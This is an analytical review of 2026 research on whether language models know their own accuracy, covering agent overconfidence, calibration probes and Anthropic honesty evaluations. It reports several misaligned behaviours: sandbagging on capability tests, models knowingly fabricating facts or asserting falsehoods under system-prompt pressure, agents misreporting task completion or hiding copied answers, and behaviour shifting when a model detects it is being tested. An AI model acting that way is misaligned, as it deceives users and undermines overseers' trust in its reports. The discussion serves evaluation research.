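In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked newer models similar questions on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the project but not run code.

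| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate, three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate, after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

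Here confidence fell during the work, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence had risen. The difference may come from having a second agent look at half-finished work, from the harder tasks, or from the models. The fall was not informative, because Claude's estimate dropped slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points on average) than on those it failed (38 points). Claude's average estimate was 10 points too low three quarters of the way through and 34 points too high once the finished patch was visible, so it depended mostly on what the model was looking at.

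For all three models, the AUROC was higher for predictions made before the work than for those made after it, although the second agent had less information beforehand. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. The proposed explanation is that a finished patch looks plausible and distracts from how hard the task was.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this only shifted all the estimates down, and a simple statistical correction using known outcomes reduced the error to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests that the agents found some real bugs.

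Consulting several models was of limited help. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome, pass or fail, on 87% of the tasks, but that shared prediction was right only 13% of the time.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests that training on code teaches agents to treat a program that runs as a finished task, which would make coding agents in particular overconfident. The paper describes an agent that worked in business-management software and almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. A misspelled field name produced an error message immediately, but a violation of company policy produced none. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for the Sonnet models' slowly rising confidence on tasks they were failing, because a long series of commands that run without errors looks like progress.

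A coding model's internal activity may contain better information than its estimates do, as Sarfati and colleagues found with forecasting models. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three small coding models at the moments they chose an action. Its AUROC for predicting success was 0.65 to 0.84 across three kinds of task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. Going from a 7-billion to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.81 on shell commands but left it about the same on database queries and Python. Like the forecasting probes, the classifier must be trained on tasks with known outcomes.

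### Recent models that underestimate themselves

The newest models in the Barkan study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025 and well behind the best models of December 2026. A small experiment from that month suggests that the error may since have changed direction. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to rate their own ability on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and they rated themselves too low. Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic's most capable public model) and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates.

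Without the background instructions that a normal chat product supplies, models also couldn't identify which version they were, or whether they were the small or the large model of that version, though they could name their family (Claude or ChatGPT).

The models then got web access and could run code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date, rather than from their own performance. Variengien suspects that a model's view of itself comes mainly from text about earlier models, and that reinforcement learning on a huge number of hard tasks does little to change it.

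Variengien labels these as quick results, so they deserve limited weight. But it is plausible that a model's view of its own abilities comes from its predecessors. If so, a model should underestimate itself by roughly the progress made since those predecessors, and the underestimate should grow when progress speeds up.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) also found underestimation, using a very different method. It tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right on 61% of those it said it didn't know. If these figures cover the same facts, GPT-5 was right on nearly everything it claimed to know, since the facts it said it didn't know account for about 38 of the 76 points. Telling models to answer as of a past date removed most of their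 claims to prior knowledge without reducing their accuracy, so the instruction changed only what they reported knowing.

Trends in overconfidence can mislead because the error can change direction. Imagine a family of four models that always put their chance of success at 70%, while their actual success rates are 40%, 55%, 70% and then 85%. None of these estimates reflects the model's own ability, yet overconfidence falls from 30 points to 15 to 0 over the first three models, which could be mistaken for steady improvement to excellent self-knowledge. The fourth model is 15 points underconfident. The Claude trend in the first experiment could in principle be the early part of such a pattern, although the rise in AUROC counts against it.

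A correction that works for one generation of models can make a later generation's estimates worse. A developer who learned to subtract 15 points from the second model's estimates would double the fourth model's error by doing the same.

We shouldn't combine these studies into a single trend, though, because rating oneself on a general index, claiming to know a share price and estimating the chance of fixing a particular bug are different judgments. A model could be underconfident in the first two and overconfident in the third. GPT-5.2-Codex was still very overconfident about its patches in February 2026.

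Whether a model overestimates or underestimates itself also matters for safety. Barkan and colleagues consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and wants to score 30%. If it believes it can solve 90%, it will honestly attempt a third of them and score only 20%. They argue that current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice. If it believes it can solve only 40%, it will attempt three quarters and score 45%, revealing more ability than it intended. Better self-knowledge would reduce both errors, so it would also help a deceptive system.

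### Acting on confidence without stating it

All the estimates so far were numbers that a model wrote when asked, but a model that is bad at producing percentages might still make good use of its uncertainty. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report on the forum LessWrong, tests this without asking for a number. In its Delegate Game, the model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier record it has seen. To maximize the team's score, the model should pass along the questions it is likely to get wrong.

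The researchers had already recorded which questions each model got right on its own. They scored self-knowledge as the correlation between answering a question in the game and having got it right before, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The best score was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the invented contractor who accepted six contracts and won four. Most models scored above zero, so there was a real signal. But only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what always answering or always delegating would have earned, and it did so on just two of the four question sets.

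Some of that signal may come from the questions themselves. A long question may be harder for everyone, and a model can learn to delegate long questions without assessing what it knows. After the researchers controlled for several such cues, newer and larger models still tended to do better. Results also varied a lot between families. Claude models did well, Gemini models did poorly, and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. The report attributes part of this variation to post-training, which the differences between families in the BigCodeBench experiment also seem to point to.

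The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answers. The model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. It is told that this answer was wrong and asked for a different one. A model that can work out its earlier answer can avoid repeating it. Since answers shift a little whenever the wording of a prompt changes, the researchers compared the results with those from a control prompt, in which the earlier answer had only been "lost in transmission".

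Several models changed their answers more often than in the control, and newer and larger models did so more. But even the best achieved only about a quarter of the change that perfect anticipation would produce. A model could do much better by picking at random from four options, which would change its answer 75% of the time without it knowing its original answer.

GPT-4.1 showed the strongest evidence of real anticipation. It often switched to the option it had originally ranked second, and its probabilities became more concentrated instead of noisier. The same model did poorly in the Delegate Game, so sensing whether one knows an answer and anticipating what one will say seem to be separate abilities. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (ICLR 2026) reports that both have strengthened in frontier models released since early 2024. Because this trend is measured over release dates,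 it combines the effects of size and training.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard for such claims by requiring a test of introspection that a model can't pass using cues in the input alone. They re-examined an earlier experiment in which models seemed to predict facts about their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. They didn't examine the Delegate Game, but their objection applies wherever its researchers missed a cue, and more strongly to contracts built from problems that every model solved or every model failed. A good test needs questions that look equally hard but that one model can answer and another can't. The 2022 experiment with two models trained on different text came close to this and found only a small difference.

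## What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

Training a model to predict its own success usually improves its scores, as Kadavath and colleagues found with P(IK). The model may have learned to recognize its mistakes, or only to detect how settled its answer is, and better scores don't show which. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, and their answer depends on how familiar the questions are.

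### The experiment

The researchers used ten open-weight models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The multiple-choice questions had four or ten options and came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), a large set of medical exam questions, and 120,000 arithmetic problems that the team generated. The models predicted their success before answering and could not write out their reasoning.

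Yax and colleagues split the training and test questions by topic. The medical predictors, for example, trained on 18 topics such as surgery and pharmacology and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The team chose the held-out topics so that the models were about as accurate on them as on the training topics. In arithmetic, the training and test questions were much more alike. The held-out category was easy multiplication, while training included easy addition and harder multiplication.

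A model's accuracy on a question, as the paper defines it, is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is largest, at $\log M$, when every option is equally likely, so consistency runs from 0 (an even spread) to 1 (all the probability on one option). A model that assigns 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

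As with P(IK), the team trained a single-number output at the end of the network, here a probe, and lightly adjusted the model's weights. Training minimized the squared difference between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy. The adjusted network could no longer answer questions, so it served only to predict the original model's accuracy.

### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

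Before training, models' stated percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model and dataset. Some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated percentage.

The average doesn't show a serious weakness in the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B, which tracked the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. On the medical test, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high on many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower than that.

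A predictor that could detect only consistency would behave in much the same way. If a model spreads its answers evenly over four options, its accuracy is exactly 25%, and a competent model's firm answers are right more often than that. Without some other clue that a firm answer is wrong, the predictor has no basis for predicting an accuracy below 25%.

On arithmetic, the same model's confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly (0.99, against 0.84 for consistency). To check whether this was due to the subject or to the similarity of the test questions, the researchers tested each predictor on all the datasets. In the table, positive numbers mean that confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency, and negative numbers mean the reverse.

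| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medicine | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

The arithmetic predictors had learned how well the model does on arithmetic, and relied on consistency outside arithmetic. Likewise, for individual questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the less a test question resembled the training questions.

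The predictors also learned to track consistency early in training. They learned the model's accuracy on the training questions only later, and for MMLU-Pro and medicine this never extended to the held-out topics. Stopping training early therefore gives a rather different predictor from stopping late, though the one trained longer would look far better on its training questions.

Since a model's final layers directly encode its answer probabilities, the probe might simply have picked up consistency there. Repeating all the experiments with the probe halfway through the network left consistency tracking on MMLU-Pro and medicine almost unchanged, but removed most of the accuracy tracking on arithmetic.

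Comparing two correlations can't show that trained confidence contains no information beyond consistency. The test is whether, among equally consistent answers, the right ones still get higher confidence than the wrong ones. This test also matters most for extrapolation.

### How a score can rise without better error detection

Yax and colleagues point out that the more competent a model is, the better its consistency predicts whether it is right. Self-knowledge can therefore appear to improve with capability even if models get no better at detecting mistakes they make consistently.

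Imagine two models that each answer 100 questions. The weaker one gets 60 right, and 10 of its 40 errors are consistent, meaning it gives the same wrong answer every time. The stronger one gets 95 right, and 4 of its 5 errors are consistent. Suppose all the right answers are consistent too, and each model gives 100% confidence to consistent answers and 0% to the rest.

| Invented model | Errors | Consistent errors | Consistent answers that are right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
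|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40 | 10 | 60 of 70 (86%) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Stronger | 5 | 4 | 95 of 99 (96%) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The stronger model looks better calibrated, and its confident answers are more trustworthy. But the weaker model's confidence flags 30 of its 40 errors, while the stronger model's flags one of its five. Among consistent answers, both models have an AUROC of 0.5, so neither can distinguish its errors from its correct answers better than chance.

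AUROC over all the answers reveals the problem in this case, but ECE and the Brier score don't. *BAS* (2026), a paper on how useful model confidence is for decisions, found that more accurate models tended to have lower calibration error, as did larger models among those whose sizes were known. Lower calibration error benefits users, but fewer mistakes alone could explain it, as with the larger assistants on MMLU.

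Some evidence suggests that real models resemble the invented ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) asked nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, science and trivia questions. They counted an error as consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's default answer. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, while consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

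Post-training and reasoning seem to have effects in the same direction. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that post-trained models repeated 68.4% of their confident errors identically when sampled again. A measure of how much answers vary in meaning had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by running the same Qwen3 models with and without it. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 32-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, for example, that chance rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models mostly got wrong by a factor of 2.7 on average. So the models made fewer errors, but their errors were more consistent, much like the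 stronger invented model's.

Althoubi found that in the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability on the answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off but wrong when reasoning was on. A confidence signal that works for one kind of model may therefore be misleading in another.

Yax and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may be undetectable from within a model, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Tan and colleagues' results suggest this is a bit too pessimistic. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a consistency measure scored an AUROC of 0.46 at telling consistent errors from right answers, no better than guessing. A probe trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.79, and one trained only on trivia still scored 0.73. The model's internal activity can therefore be used to tell many consistent errors from right answers, though the same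 probes did much better on inconsistent errors.

Probes that predict a model's accuracy don't necessarily detect knowledge that only the model has. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the model's own activity scored 0.83, and a probe on a different 3-billion-parameter model shown the same answers scored 0.81. The probes may mostly be detecting the kinds of questions and answers where models in general tend to make mistakes.

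### Predicting behavior is easier than predicting truth

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier and more hopeful result in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers without first writing them, such as whether the answer to a given prompt would be an even number or what its second character would be. They then trained a different model on the same data and compared the two.

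On unfamiliar tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior did not close this gap. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Training GPT-4o on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its behavior, and its predictions then matched its new behavior more often than its old behavior (35.4% against 21.7%), though it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behavior.

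Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of introspection, meaning access to facts about oneself that don't come from the training data. They suspected that a model internally simulates its answer and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write.

This result is compatible with that of Yax and colleagues. A model that can predict its own answers can also estimate how concentrated they are, which is enough to track its consistency on any topic. But simulating an answer doesn't reveal whether it is true. Binder and colleagues noted that the properties they tested are simple functions of the answer, whereas correctness depends on a fact about the world that the model can't directly check.

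Later work has mostly found that the advantage shrinks or vanishes when models predict correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, presumably because it knew more of the correct answers.

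Such comparisons may hide a small advantage, because models tend to get the same questions right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no consistent self-advantage on the full test sets. When they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a probe on the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This makes sense if a model has some private information about whether it has stored a particular fact, but not about whether it will make a mistake in a calculation.

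The evidence on behavior is more mixed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behavior. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behavior more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones.

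In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to report whether removing a hint would change its answer, using labels that described the model as it was before training. Its behavior drifted somewhat during training, and on exam questions where the old and new behavior differed, its reports matched the new behavior 79% of the time. The effect disappeared unless the training also kept the model's behavior close to the original. If the result holds in larger models, a developer might not need to relabel everything whenever a model changes, at least for reports about behavior.

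### What a frontier-scale test would have to show

The models in the 2026 consistency study were small, compressed to save memory, and limited to multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The same training might teach a frontier model something that a 9-billion-parameter model can't learn, but the study doesn't show whether the results change with model size.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides the nearest evidence from larger models, including GPT-4o and a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. Each model gave an answer and a confidence, and later chose whether to show that answer to a user or say "I don't know". In both reasoning and non-reasoning models, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. But Kumaran didn't train the models to predict their accuracy, so his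 results don't show what such training could achieve.

A convincing test would train a frontier model to predict its accuracy on some subjects, then test it on distant ones, using only questions that it answers the same way nearly every time. If its trained confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, the model has learned to predict more than its own consistency. Repeating the test on models of several sizes would show whether this ability grows with scale, which an overall calibration score could not show for the reasons above.

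The test should also include a second model of similar ability, trained on the same record of successes and failures. If the second model predicts the first model's results just as well on questions where the two models' results differ, the skill is a general sense of which questions are hard. That would still be useful, but it would not be self-knowledge in the sense of access to private information.

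Such a test takes more work with strong models because they make fewer errors. If a model makes 4 consistent errors per 100 questions, collecting 200 of them takes 5,000 questions with reliable answers. Some of the apparent errors will also be mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 very hard science questions wrong, and it lists flawed questions among the possible reasons. Someone would have to recheck every apparent error by hand, and the share that turn out to be the test writers' mistakes will probably be larger for better models.

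## Factual honesty in the frontier models of 2026

Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their best models, but some publish simpler tests of whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. Anthropic's are the easiest to follow over time. The company released several leading models between April and November 2026, each with a system card, a report of safety and capability results. If self-knowledge grows with capability, each new model should bluff less than the one before.

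Anthropic calls its strongest model line Mythos, and since version 5 each Mythos model has had a public counterpart named Fable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Opus is a separate and somewhat less capable line.

### Counting admissions of ignorance

A closed-book test asks factual questions without letting the model search, so the model has to answer from memory. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the net score is

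$$\text{net score} = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Abstentions count as zero and a wrong answer costs one point, so guessing pays above the 50% break-even point derived earlier.

Mythos Preview, the April model, had the highest net scores (correct minus incorrect answers) of any Claude model on three closed-book tests. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) treats this as a sign of better calibration, but a model can have a higher net score without being better calibrated. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right scores 0.60 even if it can't tell which 20 are wrong, while a model with perfect self-knowledge that knows 55 answers and abstains on the other 45 scores only 0.55.

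One of the three tests, AA-Omniscience, reappears in Anthropic's later cards. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and covers about 40 topics of economic or academic interest.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a net score of 0.49 on AA-Omniscience. The model's accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher. These are probably percentage points, in which case the net score rose by about 5 points and abstentions fell by about 17.

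Whether that is progress depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones leave the user slightly worse off (11 − 12 = −1). The user breaks even when a wrong answer does about 1.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. A student checking general knowledge may well prefer Opus 5, but a lawyer checking citations probably shouldn't, at least on this evidence.

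Mythos 5.1, released in September, is harder to defend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. The extra wrong answers roughly cancelled out the extra right ones, so anyone who minds a wrong answer more than they value a right one would have been better off with Mythos 5.

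Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, notes in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that the model declined to answer only 2% of the questions. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 57 points, so it was right on about 77.5% of the questions and wrong on about 20.5%.

We can also estimate the shares for Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a transcription of the charts in the April card, gives 70.8% correct. Anthropic's later rankings put the model's net score between Opus 5's 0.49 and Mythos 5.1's 0.57, which gives a range for the share of wrong answers and therefore for the share of abstentions. The last column of the table shows how often each model abstained on the questions it didn't answer correctly.

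| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Misses it admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 71% | 14–22% | 7–15% | 25–53% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 77.5% | 20.5% | 2% | 9% |

The comparison is rough because the April card describes 42 topics and the later cards describe 41, so the questions may differ a little. But the drop in admitted misses is too large for a change of one topic to explain.

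### How more knowledge can hide less candor

The net score combines how much a model knows with how often it abstains when it doesn't know. In the next table, the invented older model knows 64 of 100 answers. On the other 36, it abstains 24 times and gets 12 wrong. The newer model knows 73 answers, but it guesses on nearly all of the other 27 and gets only two right. The last row shows how the newer model would score if it abstained on two thirds of what it doesn't know, as the older one does.

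| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Misses it admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 64 | 12 | 24 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Newer | 75 | 23 | 2 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Newer, with the older model's caution | 73 | 9 | 18 | 0.64 | 67% |

The newer model knows nine more answers than the older one, but its bluffing cancels the gain, so the two have the same net score. Someone who saw only the net scores would conclude that nothing had changed.

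An outside ranking of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, shows a similar split. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model came first on both accuracy and Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience Index, which balances factual recall against invented answers. But it ranked 15th on the non-hallucination rate, which is roughly how often a model abstains when it would otherwise be wrong and is similar to the last column above. That rate is misleading on its own, since a model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score.

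Mowshowitz plausibly attributes Mythos 5.1's result to overconfidence, but abstention figures can't establish that. Mythos 5.1 was right on about 79% of the questions it answered. If it had 79% confidence in every one of those answers, it would be like the invented model A, with perfect calibration and no discrimination, and it would still do best by answering. To distinguish this possibility from overconfidence, Anthropic would have to publish the model's confidence in each answer.

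The share of misses a model admits could also fall as it improves, even if it is no worse at recognizing when it is uncertain, because of the kind of error that remains. Tan and colleagues found that, in smaller models, growth mostly removes errors that vary between attempts and leaves those a model repeats every time. A model is unlikely to abstain when it would always give the same answer.

Still, a very capable model can abstain often. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview questions in 12 languages, each based on a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of those languages when Google built the test. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that the model was wrong on 12.1% and said it was unsure on 55.2%. It therefore admitted uncertainty on about 82% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, far more than on AA-Omniscience. Perhaps these questions look obscure, so a model can tell from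 the wording that it probably doesn't know the answer. That would be useful, but it's closer to recognizing a type of question than to knowing the limits of its own memory.

### Contradicting a belief under pressure

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests whether a model says what it believes, which abstention tests can't measure. The tester first finds out what the model believes about a claim, then pressures it to say otherwise through the user's message or the system prompt (background instructions from whoever deploys the model). The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model doesn't contradict its belief. A model passes if it repeats something false that it believes, so the test separates honesty from accuracy.

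The figures below come from Mowshowitz's review and from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, in order of release.

| Model | Honesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 90.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 95.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 91% |
| Opus 5 | 95% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% |

The rate goes up and down with no clear trend, although Anthropic's models became much more capable over the same months. The last drop, 6 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, is too large to be noise, since the standard error of an 85% rate on 904 prompts is about 1.2 points. Mythos 5.1 also contradicted itself about three times as often as Opus 5.

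Anthropic traced the drop to system prompts instructing the model to assert falsehoods, such as that aliens built the pyramids or that the moon landing was fake. Mythos 5.1 identified the claim as false in its reasoning but wrote it anyway, partly because it judged the request low-harm.

This can be reasonable. A company might want a conspiracy theorist for a game, and refusing to play the part would be silly. But a user may not see the system prompt and would then read only the false claim, and the model itself decided which falsehoods were harmless. The case matters for plans that rely on honest reports because the model's self-knowledge was fine. It knew the truth and reported something else, and a better-informed model could do the same.

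In April, Anthropic ran a milder test that didn't instruct models to say anything false. It asked them about made-up concepts and research, first directly ("Does X exist?") and then in a way that assumed X was real ("How is X typically applied?"). Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it said X didn't exist when asked directly but went along with the second question. It found Mythos Preview the most consistent of the models it compared.

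### Inventing an answer knowingly

The July card for Opus 5 also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Some of the evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, a tool Anthropic used to translate the model's internal activity at each token into a short English description. Another Claude model read these descriptions alongside the transcript and looked for places where the internal activity didn't fit what the model had written. It repeatedly found cases where the model made up facts while its internal activity represented them as fabrications. Mowshowitz reports that the September card has similar examples for Mythos 5.1.

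This finding doesn't show how often models fabricate knowingly, because Anthropic mostly applied the tool to an early version of Opus 5 and to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The tool is also a trained system, and its descriptions can be wrong. But the finding fits the earlier evidence from probes, which found information about correctness that the models' stated confidence didn't convey. If a model makes some of its confident errors knowingly, better self-knowledge wouldn't prevent them.

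Opus 5 came close to the maximum score on a test that Anthropic labels "overconfidence", ahead of every earlier Claude model. In the test, a simulated teammate shows the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar tool and asks for something similar. A careful model reads the documentation before running anything that might change the system.

These results are compatible. A model can be careful about running an unfamiliar command when it has documentation to read, yet still guess confidently about a half-remembered fact when it has nothing to consult. The command test measures whether the model looks things up, and it can't measure further improvement because Opus 5 already scores near the maximum.

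### Leaving out what went wrong

A model can also mislead by omission when it describes its own work. Suppose a coding agent can't finish a job because a file is missing, and its report doesn't mention the file. The agent may not have noticed the problem, or may have noticed it and left it out.

Adding a general instruction to report obstacles can help test whether an agent knew that a file was missing. If the agent then mentions the file, it presumably already had the information, since the instruction didn't say which file was missing. That would be the more hopeful case, because developers could easily fix the failure to report. A new version of a model could likewise become less forthcoming without becoming less aware of its failures.

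Anthropic audited Mythos 5.1 by having other models run simulated conversations with it and score the results. Across about 4,100 investigations, Anthropic found that the model misreported its inputs significantly less than earlier models did and made fewer false claims to have finished a task. But Mowshowitz points out that once Mythos 5.1 had copied an answer, it disclosed this even less often than older models did.

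Between June and September, Anthropic's best model became more honest about whether it had finished its work, less honest when an operator asked it to say something false, and less likely to admit that it didn't know a fact. A single honesty score would hide the changes that matter most for a given use.

### Judging whether an idea is new

The November card for Mythos 5.2 describes a weakness in judging research ideas, which, unlike trivia questions, usually have no answer key. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the findings from a trial that gave participants 16 hours to work with the model on one of two problems, involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths.

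Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the time without it. Yet Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and about which technical details mattered. It overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers only superficially related to the problem.

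Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 shares these failures of judgment with earlier models. This is a small piece of evidence against the extrapolation, because graders still found the same kind of misjudgment even though the model could replace nearly 80% more expert work than Opus 5.5.

The evidence is thin because it consists of expert impressions from a single exercise, with no calibration error or AUROC to support the word "calibrated". But judging novelty is close to the kind of task that matters most for automated research. A program can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, but checking whether an idea is new requires knowing the field well enough to recognize what the idea resembles. A model that overrates its own ideas would at best waste reviewers' time and at worst persuade a reviewer who knows less than it does.

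### Why successive releases are weak evidence about scale

As with the Claude models in the coding experiments, Anthropic doesn't disclose the sizes of these models, and it can change the training between versions. We therefore can't tell which change made Mythos 5.1 lose 6 points on MASK, only that whatever made the model more capable did not also make it more honest under pressure.

Comparing Opus with Mythos doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Opus 5 is less capable overall than the Mythos 5 generation but did better on MASK than Mythos 5 or 5.1. Mythos Preview, the strongest Claude model when Anthropic announced it, did slightly better than Opus 5, so these results don't show a consistent decline in honesty as capability increases.

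The tests also change. Anthropic made its false-premise test harder for Mythos Preview because nearly all earlier models had passed the old one. It also added translated questions to its 12-language test, which had previously asked each question only in its original language. These changes are sensible, but they make the new scores incomparable with those in older cards.

One comparison in the April card overstates how much Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6. To test whether models invent missing information, Anthropic used 500 prompts that called for a tool the model didn't have and 500 that referred to something absent, such as an attachment nobody had sent. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of invention on both sets, but Anthropic notes beside the comparison that it selected the prompts for places where Opus 4.6 tended to fail. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of prompts,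 and their failures are unrelated. The second will fail on only 10% of the prompts the first failed on, so on those prompts it will look ten times better. Mythos Preview was probably still a real improvement, since it also beat the other models.

A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by the forum user cheema, describes a check in which an AI judge examined a model's internal activity during audits. The judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior.

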